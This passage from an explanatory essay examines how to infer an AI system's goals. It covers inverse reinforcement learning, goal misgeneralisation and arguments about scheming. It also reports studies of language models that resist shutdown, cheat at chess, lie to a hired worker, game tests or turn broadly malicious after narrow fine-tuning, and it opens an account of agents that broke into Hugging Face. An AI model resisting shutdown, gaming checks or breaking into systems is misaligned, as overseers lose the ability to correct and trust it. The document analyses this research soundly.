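(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for arriving in each state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent follows its policy, P_a contains those probabilities when it takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality means that the agent could never gain by departing from its policy for one step.

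Suppose an agent on a row of three squares always moves right and, once at the right-hand end, stays there. Call the rewards for the left, middle and right squares l, m and r, and let γ be 0.9. The test then comes down to two conditions:

m ≤ r and l ≤ 0.1m + 0.9r.

Infinitely many rewards meet them, including these four:

| Left | Middle | Right | What the agent pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | The right-hand end |
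| −1 | 0 | 0 | Staying away from the left-hand end |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | Either end, but preferably the right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

An agent that values both ends could stay on the left and collect 0.8 at every step, for a discounted total of 8. It leaves because going to the right-hand end is worth 9. The row of zeros passes the test because every policy is optimal for an agent that values nothing.

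Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but a wide margin is not evidence that the agent has that reward.

### Observing the agent in many environments

Some rewards differ only in their units. Amin and Singh point out that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same choices in every environment, because subtracting 1 from each number in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second. They treat such rewards as the same goal. Other rewards represent different goals but lead to the same actions in the environment the observer has seen. Behaviour in a well-chosen new environment can distinguish these.

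On the row of squares, an experimenter could wall off the right-hand end. An agent that avoids the left would then stay in the middle, and one that values both ends would go left. An agent that values only the right-hand end might do either. Amin and Singh give a similar example in which an agent takes the shortest route to a square x in a maze. It might also value another square, y, but visit it only when y lies on a shortest route to x. A second maze shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the two compare.

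Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs few experiments to work out an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst squares by offering the agent choices between pairs. The agent then chooses between staying on another square and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 75% chance of leading to the best, the other square's reward is three quarters of the way from the worst square's reward to the best's. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine the reward to within about a thousandth of the original range. A single environment can test all the squares at once.

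Observing an agent in only one environment can leave large errors in the rewards inferred from its behaviour. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error for any square averaged more than 5.

An agent that values nothing might do anything, including act exactly as if it valued something, so no number of experiments can rule it out. Amin and Singh set this case aside and assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) relaxes the optimality assumption slightly by considering agents that favour better actions but choose with some randomness of a known form, and shows that two environments are typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts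 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of agent but acknowledges that real people do not fit this idealised model.

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour requires an assumption about how the system chooses actions to pursue a goal. Trained networks may not fit that assumption, especially on unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious problem because the environments that would show which of two goals an agent has are often ones in which it never trained. If an agent goes left after an experimenter walls off the right-hand end of its environment, it might value the left, or it might not know what to do.

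### Three accounts of an agent that goes right

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts well. They are concerned with human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. The planner may be rational, biased or hopeless. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair for which

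p(R) = π.

We observe only a system's behaviour, its policy π, which depends on two unknowns, the reward and the planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Any proposed reward is consistent with π given some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Consider an agent that goes right in every situation. At least three pairs match its behaviour:

| Account | Reward for going right | Reward for going left | Planner |
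|---|---|---|---|
| Competent seeker of the right | 1 | 0 | Picks the move with the highest reward |
| Perfectly incompetent seeker of the left | −1 | 0 | Picks the move with the lowest reward |
| Rule-follower with no reward | 0 | 0 | Goes right whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so the observer would learn nothing new by testing the agent in another corridor. All three accounts predict that the agent will go right in that corridor too.

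The accounts differ on what would help the agent. Carrying it to the right would give it what it wants if it seeks the right, and the opposite if it seeks the left. Fitting a better planner would make it turn round if it seeks the left, but not if it seeks the right. The choice of account therefore matters to anyone who wants to serve a person's preferences or modify a system, but not to someone who only wants to predict what the unmodified system will do.

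Someone might find it absurd that an agent could aim to go left and always choose the worst move for doing so, since always finding the worst move takes as much skill as always finding the best. This objection is based on a view about what planners are like, not on anything the agent has done.

### Why simplicity does not decide

Choosing the simplest account may not show which goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy is 500 bits long. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no matching pair can be much shorter than 500 bits. The three pairs in the table need not be much longer. The rule-follower's program adds an instruction to ignore the reward. The program for the seeker of the right adds a reward of 1 for whatever the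 policy does and an instruction to pick the highest reward. The program for the seeker of the left is the same except for two added minus signs.

Suppose a planner p, given a reward R, produces an agent's behaviour. The reversed planner, which treats any reward as p would treat its negative, produces the same behaviour when given −R. This holds for any agent, so every goal has an opposite that is almost as simple and fits the behaviour equally well.

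Choosing whichever pair is shorter by a few bits would make the result depend on the programming language. One language might have a command for picking the highest number and need an extra symbol to pick the lowest, while another might be the other way round. Whoever chose the language would then have made an assumption about whether the agent wants to go right or left. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that similar problems arise for measures that count a program's running time.

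Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for people, preferring simpler accounts leads to the wrong ones. A sensible account of a person has to say which actions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can predict what people will pay without deciding how much of each price was a mistake, so an account that also identifies the mistakes has to contain extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture, because nobody has a precise definition of a sensible account. The argument is weaker for a simple machine with few biases to describe, but the problem with minus signs still applies.

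### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer who wants to choose between the accounts has to make assumptions about goals or rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and say that observation alone cannot supply them. The observer can rule out the incompetent seeker of the left by assuming that the agent usually prefers better moves to worse ones, and the rule-follower by assuming that the agent values something. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

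A reasonable assumption about how people make mistakes can still lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. If the observer assumes that people make only random errors, someone who makes the same mistake every day will seem to want the result.

Looking inside an agent may help identify its goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he will. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but either would explain the call. If Alice were a program, one could look inside it to check whether it calls when the cards make it likely to win or when Bob's behaviour makes it unlikely to win.

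But this check relies on knowing that the variable called "card_estimate" estimates Alice's chances from the cards, and its name is not evidence that it does, as the sorting robot's renamed rule showed. Another check is to watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Most people would find the result conclusive, but only because they assume that she would act sensibly on what she knew.

### Grue and quus

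Two well-known philosophical puzzles have a similar structure. In "Fact, Fiction, and Forecast" (1955), Nelson Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

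"Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". Which description seems simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Goodman's solution was to trust the terms that people have successfully used in past predictions.

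In "Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language" (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The correct answer to 68 + 57 is 125 under addition and 5 under quus. Kripke argues that even knowing what the person would say does not settle which rule they mean. Someone who answered 5 might be following quus correctly or making a mistake in addition.

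Running a network with fixed weights shows what it outputs for 68 + 57, just as one more example can distinguish the rule x from the rule x³. But if the network outputs 5, the result does not show whether it failed at addition or succeeded at something else. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a system has an unusual reward or a bad planner.

A network also cannot follow every rule that a philosopher can invent. For example, it cannot change its behaviour on a certain date unless something in its input indicates the date. Researchers can therefore concentrate on rules that differ in how they respond to something the network can detect, such as the position of a coin.

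### What inductive bias rules out

Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue, even though the green emeralds seen so far don't rule it out. One can similarly reply that, although many rules fit a network's training data, its inductive bias makes it far more likely to learn some than others.

There is good evidence that ordinary training can avoid solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even when such solutions are nearby. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some image classifiers with an added reward for doing badly on images outside the training set. These classifiers were almost perfect on the training images but did little better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet the ordinary classifier in the example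 got 98.5% of new images right.

However, the new images came from the same kind of data as the training images. On unfamiliar inputs, the 100 copies of BERT disagreed widely, and the CoinRun agents consistently followed the wrong rule. So the evidence shows that some continuations are more likely than others, but not that the likely ones are those the designers intended.

It is less clear whether inductive bias can help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It might if the three accounts describe different mechanisms. For example, a network that worked out the best way to go left and then did the opposite would contain an unnecessary step, which training might tend to remove. But if the accounts all describe the same mechanism, no fact about how training produced that mechanism can favour one account over another.

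### Goals that are ambiguous in training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about goals that agree in training. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other objective. Their lemma has three conditions:

- **Ambiguity:** in every training situation, U and Ũ have exactly the same set of optimal policies.
- **Divergence:** in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly on U.
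- **Indifference:** the training method may produce any agent that is optimal for U in all the training situations.

If all three hold, training may produce an agent that misgeneralises.

The proof starts with an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so training may produce it. When the objectives diverge, it still competently pursues Ũ but does very badly on U. For instance, if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, an agent that perfectly pursues the end is also perfect at collecting coins, but it no longer is if the coin is moved.

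The lemma depends mostly on the condition of indifference, which sets aside any inductive bias that might exclude the bad agent. Friedl and colleagues define this condition in terms of what the developers know, so one can read the lemma as a warning to developers who know nothing about their training method except that it produces optimal agents. The lemma establishes that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is, and would hold even if the training method produced the bad agent once in a billion runs.

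The requirement of exact ambiguity is also strict. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels removes the ambiguity, because running to the end is then no longer optimal. The lemma does not cover objectives that are almost as good as the intended one. These can also cause trouble, as in the keys and chests example, because real training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to systems that answer questions. In their example, a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to predict the labels. If every label in training is right, the system may learn either to judge whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These give different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, there is no ambiguity, because predicting the engineer's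 verdict earns more reward than judging the code correctly.

### Can one count goals?

Some writers argue that a system is likely to have an unintended goal, because there are many more unintended goals than intended ones. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if one draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X.

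Carlsmith's "Scheming AIs" applies this reasoning to schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them, whereas other systems need a fairly specific goal to do well in training. The argument is that there are more ways to be a schemer, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version, only that the many ways of being a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously.

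Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can never learn anything general. They give the example of a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 training problems right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet networks trained this way do learn to add.

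They say the mistake comes from misusing the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason not to. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if one treats every orientation of a die in space as equally likely, one should expect it to come to rest on a corner about as often as in any other position.

Their most radical objection is that systems have no definite goals to count. In this view, which they call goal reductionism, a trained network has a collection of habits that different situations activate, and a "goal" is a summary of the resulting behaviour. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, and answer that nothing makes one description exactly right.

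Belrose and Pope also imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They argue that such a program would exploit oddities in the classifier rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits. The example supports their claim that an explicit score inside a system need not describe its behaviour well, although patients would still go without surgery if staff followed that plan.

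In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected counting argument, which counts programs instead of functions. Another commenter explained that counting programs amounts to giving simpler rules more weight. Suppose all programs are 10 bits long. A rule that needs 3 of the bits leaves 7 free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs follow it. A rule that needs 8 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs do. The corrected argument therefore no longer predicts that networks will fail to learn addition.

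The corrected argument is harder to dismiss, but its defenders can no longer rely on counting alone. They have to show that unintended goals outweigh intended ones once simplicity is taken into account. One commenter said they do on any reasonable estimate, but gave no calculation. A critic pointed to CoinRun, where randomly placing the coin in a small share of levels was enough to get the agents to go for it, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

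Belrose and Pope are right that we cannot infer the probability of possible goals from their number without a measure of what training favours. But their addition example does not show that training favours the intended goal. An agent that runs to the end of each level also generalises perfectly to new levels of the familiar kind, so we would expect this kind of success from either goal.

The worry also remains if goals are only summaries of behaviour, as goal reductionism holds. The question then becomes how often training produces policies that skilfully do something harmful on unfamiliar inputs. Answering it requires measurements of the training method, such as Brown and Young's predictions of maze agents' preferences from the agents' training history. Nobody has comparable measurements for the advanced systems that the dispute is mostly about.

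### Keeping the skill and changing the aim

A test on unfamiliar inputs can separate two goals if they would lead to different actions in a situation that researchers can create and in which the agent is still competent. For example, moving the cheese separated the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner, and the mouse went to the corner. Such a test cannot rule out a goal that would lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has tried, or decide between accounts that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

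An agent may also pursue one goal in the situations that researchers test and another elsewhere. The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* is about whether an agent could do this skilfully. It starts from a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a network trained by gradient descent can behave intelligently only by using parts that were active in training. The person who opened the discussion offered a more hopeful conjecture based on this, that if a situation is too different from training for a system to keep its intended aim, it will also be too different for the system to act intelligently. A counterexample would be an agent trained to fight for one army that defects to another in a new situation and fights just as well.

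The conjecture does not follow from Christiano's remark. A situation can be unfamiliar as a whole even if it requires only familiar skills. Fighting for the other army, for example, uses the same skills, and only the choice of side is new. As one participant puts it, the regularities that keep a system's aims aligned may break down sooner than those its abilities depend on.

Small agents provide evidence against the conjecture. The agent that followed a partner through the coloured spheres still got past obstacles when the partner led it in the wrong order. Following the partner explains its behaviour both before and after the order changed, so its aim did not change. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied comes closer to a change of aim, since it found its way to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Whether or not this counts as a change of aim, the mouse's skill at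 finding its way does not determine where it will go.

One participant suggested shutting a system down whenever its input is too unfamiliar. A separate network would try to compress each input using patterns from the training data, and the system would make a controlled stop if too much of the input couldn't be compressed. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw daylight would then halt. Another participant replied that a new machine on the factory floor might look familiar enough to pass the check and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong thing. Similarly, a CoinRun level with the coin in a new place only rearranges things the agent has already seen.

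## Goals and tendencies in language models under unusual tests

When researchers move the coin in CoinRun, the difference between the new levels and the old ones is obvious. The difference between a test and the training data is seldom so clear for large language models, because they have trained on so much text that almost any prompt resembles some of it. Calling a prompt unfamiliar because the model gives its words a low probability only restates that the model did not predict them. A message in the middle of a maths exercise saying that a computer is about to shut down is a rare combination of common things. The training data will have included shutdown messages in technical manuals and novels in which computers refuse to be switched off. A model may also recognise a very odd situation as a test.

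Any goal a maze agent has comes from its training, whereas a language model usually gets its goal from the prompt. If a model gets round an obstacle to finish a user's task, its behaviour is organised around an outcome, but the user chose that outcome. It is harder to tell whether the model also has a goal that nobody gave it. Examples in the prompt can make it unclear whether a goal was given, as when Gopher learned from ten examples to ask a needless question.

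Language models can also play characters. A model that has learned to continue any kind of text can continue a villain's speech or a nurse's. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can still make it play a different character. When a model writes a sinister plan, the goal in the plan may belong to a character that the model stops playing when the prompt changes.

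### Random and systematic errors

Before asking which goal lies behind a model's failures, one can ask whether the failures are consistent at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, put the same questions to the same model many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

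Suppose a question has four options and the correct answer is A. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and scored by squared error. A model that answers B in all ten runs has a squared bias of 1 + 1 = 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers A four times and B, C and D twice each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. Its variance is 0.72, which brings its total error to 1.2 and its error-incoherence to 0.72/1.2, or 60%.

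The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since surpassed. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs that automatic tests could check, and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The researchers generally ran each question at least 30 times. In every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

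Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting the runs of each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer runs. Increasing model size did not reliably make errors more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

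Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks. They take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. This is a reasonable reading of errors on exam questions and software repairs, but the finding is much weaker evidence that a model has no unintended goal, partly because of how the measure treats rare failures.

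Suppose a model gives the right answer in 90% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 10%. Its average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), so its squared bias is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Its total error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The measure therefore attributes 90% of the error to variance, although every failure is identical. In general, if a model fails in a share p of runs and always in the same way, its error-incoherence under squared error is

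1 − p.

The measure shows whether a model fails every time it is given a question, but not whether its failures serve a purpose. A model that deliberately sabotaged its work in one run out of a hundred, by the same method each time, would score 99%. This figure uses squared error, one of three versions of the measure that the researchers tried, with similar results in their experiments.

Low variance does not prove that a model has a goal either. Hägele and colleagues equate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has only a false belief or a bad habit. Their experiment with small networks also distinguishes having the right objective from pursuing it consistently. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks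 grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. The larger networks' errors were therefore mostly variance, even though those networks had learned the objective better.

The researchers acknowledge they could measure bias only where a correct answer existed, which limits what the results show about open-ended or hidden goals. They also believe none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect that fault to dominate as models become more capable, so they want more research on reward hacking, such as the boat-racing agent's circling to hit targets.

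### Apes, actors and desserts

Some researchers have looked for hidden goals directly, by placing models in situations that might lead them to deceive or disobey. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise this work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They consider it possible that AI systems will covertly pursue goals of their own, which the field calls scheming, but argue that the methods cannot yet show whether current systems do.

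"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on scheming in AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird", and her trainers took this as a new phrase. Nobody had worked out how often such combinations would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

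Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test that keeps out bots, but the researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing. Studies that report rates can have problems too. One study of how often models cheated at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of cheating because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they might also just be bad moves. The same study found that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this supports a claim of cheating.

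They also ask what a frightening story adds to an experiment. Many tests give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a job no matter what and to shut down, and the model sometimes follows the first. A model might be similarly inconsistent if its prompt told it to recommend one dessert but also mentioned that another was better. The two experiments would have the same structure, but nobody would cite the dessert result as evidence of danger. Such a control would show how much of the behaviour comes from the conflict in the prompt and how much from the subject matter.

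Summerfield and colleagues' last criticism concerns words such as "pretending" and "willing". Since a prompt can cast a language model in many roles, they doubt that its behaviour in one of them reveals its own beliefs or desires. Similarly, an actor who plays a gangster may threaten people convincingly on stage, and even improvise new threats, but we learn little from this about what he wants or how he will behave at home.

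One reply is that an actor playing a gangster hurts nobody, while a model connected to real tools can delete a real file even when it is playing a role. Carlsmith argues similarly in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that safety depends on how the whole system behaves on the inputs it actually meets. This is a good reason to worry about the behaviour, but we still need to predict when it will occur. If the model acts like a gangster only in one elaborate story, the tendency belongs to the combination of the model and that story. Experimenters have to vary the story to find out how far the tendency extends.

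Researchers can also reply that a single example is enough to prove that something is possible. Those who reported that a model hid an illegal trade claimed no more than this. But almost any behaviour will turn up if someone tries enough prompts, so the value of an example depends on how hard researchers searched for it. Summerfield and colleagues want published examples to include how often the behaviour occurs and a clear description of the circumstances.

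### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published a shutdown test in May 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had to solve basic maths problems. After the third problem, they received a warning that the computer would shut down if they requested the next one. Some OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it. Import AI commented that increasingly smart systems "really want to preserve themselves".

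Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a different explanation. The researchers rebuilt the test and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately, so even saving its answers first counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

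| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

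The 7% in the first row does not measure disobedience, because nobody had told the model to allow the shutdown. The second row, where Gemini did not comply in 16% of runs, is more informative. Its actions in those runs ranged from looking through files to trying to disable the shutdown program, and its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The instructions had told it to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting the answers, but did not specify which mattered more.

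At least three explanations fit the second row, but they make different predictions for the others.

| Explanation | Shutdown during the task, with clear priority | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|
| The model values staying on for its own sake | Resists, unless obedience is stronger | Resists, unless obedience is stronger |
| The model resists in order to finish the task | Complies, if it puts the instruction above the task | Complies |
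| The model thinks that avoiding the shutdown is part of the puzzle | Complies, if the instruction corrects the mistake | Complies |

The final version is the strongest evidence against a survival goal. Its instructions did not state any priority, yet all three models shut down once they had nothing left to do. The news of a replacement should also have strengthened any wish to survive, but it made no difference. A weak preference for staying on could still exist if obedience always outweighed it. No failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

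The clearer instructions both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by doing nothing. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been clumsy attempts to comply. There is also some support for the idea that the model treated the shutdown as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included speculation about whether the message was part of the real challenge.

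A commenter on the study objected that it had tested the wrong hypothesis. The long-standing worry about advanced AI is that a capable system will work out that it should avoid being switched off, because staying on helps with nearly any task, even if the system does not value survival for its own sake. In the commenter's view, the models did reason this way, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist a particular shutdown only because it would interrupt the current task, or might resist because training had produced a general tendency towards self-preservation. The researcher thought that the first explanation, together with ordinary obedience, accounted for all the results, so the test provided no further evidence for the second.

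The commenter rejected the distinction because a system that resists shutdown only to protect its current task will still resist in many situations if it is given many different tasks. This is a fair point about future risk, but "resists when shutdown would prevent it from completing the task" predicts the models' test results better than "wants to survive". A further test could save the model's answers automatically before shutdown. If the model still resisted, concern for the task would no longer explain why.

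In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's new wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than their own. Palisade's researchers have since said that DeepMind's key instruction did not eliminate resistance in all the models they tried. They also say that they never claimed the models had a drive to survive, and that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour. They report that, when searching for the effect, they found it on about their second attempt.

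The two groups therefore agree on more than the headlines suggested. They still differ over how easily clear instructions can prevent the behaviour, which matters to anyone who relies on such instructions. The DeepMind researchers accept that a model disabling a shutdown is dangerous even if it does so because it misread its instructions, and they classify this danger as one of accidents.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

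In the shutdown tests, researchers changed the prompt but not the network. In emergent misalignment, a small amount of extra training on one subject changes how a model behaves on others. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

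As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same kind of flawed code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a computer security class. This copy showed almost no misbehaviour on other subjects, so flawed code alone does not explain the effect. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the person supplying the code, since secretly giving someone flawed code is malicious and helping with a class is not.

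This is good evidence of a tendency because it includes a known cause, a rate and a baseline. It also suggests that the extra training changed which character the model plays. We would expect cruel answers to questions about everyday life if the model had learned to write like a malicious person, but not if it had only learned to write flawed code.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looked for such a change inside the network. The study used models that had received extra training on bad advice about a narrow topic. It analysed them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the signals in one layer of a network into many features, in this case about two million. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. OpenAI had earlier found that the extra training strengthened several features related to malicious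 characters. The new study examined the 1,000 features that the training weakened most.

The researchers tested whether these features affected behaviour by adding each one back into the network's signals while the misaligned model was answering. The feature that had weakened most had the strongest effect. Adding it back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned model and made fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. This feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, responds strongly to explanatory articles on the web and to the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies.

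Researchers could use the malicious features to make a model behave better or worse. However, many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when subtracted from a normal model. OpenAI concludes that the malicious features drive the misbehaviour and that the assistant features protect against it.

This is stronger evidence for the character explanation than the answers alone, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But the labels need some caution, because the ten most effective features also included one for sad news and one for quotations in official announcements, neither of which sounds much like a helpful assistant. Perhaps any strong push towards sober, public prose makes a malicious answer less likely. The assistant feature's better results suggest that tone is not the only cause, but the experiment does not completely separate the effects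 of tone and character.

None of this shows that the altered model has a goal. Malicious answers to unrelated questions share a style, but they do not combine to bring about any outcome. A system that wanted to harm people would also have a reason to hide it, and these models gave openly malicious answers. One could test for a harmful goal by giving such a model a long task with an opportunity to harm the user, blocking the easiest way of doing so, and seeing whether it looks for another. A model playing a determined villain might also pass this test, in which case the character would have a goal for as long as the model kept playing it.

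### Motives that fit the same training

Training can produce good behaviour without distinguishing between the motives behind it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, base a general account of AI motivations on this fact in "The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations" (2025). They treat a motive as one of many patterns of computation that influence a network's behaviour. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, so it does not favour one motive over another if both earn equal reward.

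Consider a model that trains on programming tasks and earns reward when its code passes a set of tests. Mallen and Shlegeris's account allows for several kinds of motive that would do well:

- The model may seek the reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as passing the tests.
- It may be a schemer of the kind Carlsmith described, and perform well so that its motives survive training and gain influence later.
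- It may have a collection of narrower drives, such as liking tidy code and disliking error messages, which add up to high reward in the situations it has met.

The motive the designers intended, to write code that does what the user needs, may earn slightly less reward than these other motives. Suppose 2% of the tasks have faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. A model that refuses to cheat can earn at most 98% of the available reward, while one that aims to pass the tests can earn all of it. Training then slightly favours the second model, although the two behave identically on the other 98% of tasks.

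Which motive develops also depends on inductive bias and on the network's starting point. If the network already contains a well-developed assistant character, training may strengthen that character. The account does not give the probability of each motive. It is most useful for avoiding hasty inferences, because excellent behaviour in training is evidence for every motive on the list. It also suggests where to look for differences between them. If a user asks for working code and says the tests are broken and will not count, a model motivated to help should still write working code, while one motivated only to pass the tests has no reason to.

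Carlsmith has sorted the bad behaviour reported before 2026 by apparent motive. He thinks the models mostly pursued goals that their prompts or their training in helpfulness made easy to recognise, switched between familiar characters, or tried to complete the task. In some cases they may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange, inhuman goal. He also complains that people who count bad behaviour on new inputs as evidence often fail to count good behaviour on them.

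### A motive for the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No researcher had written a scenario to tempt them into it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish why they did it. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on it with one from Redwood Research.

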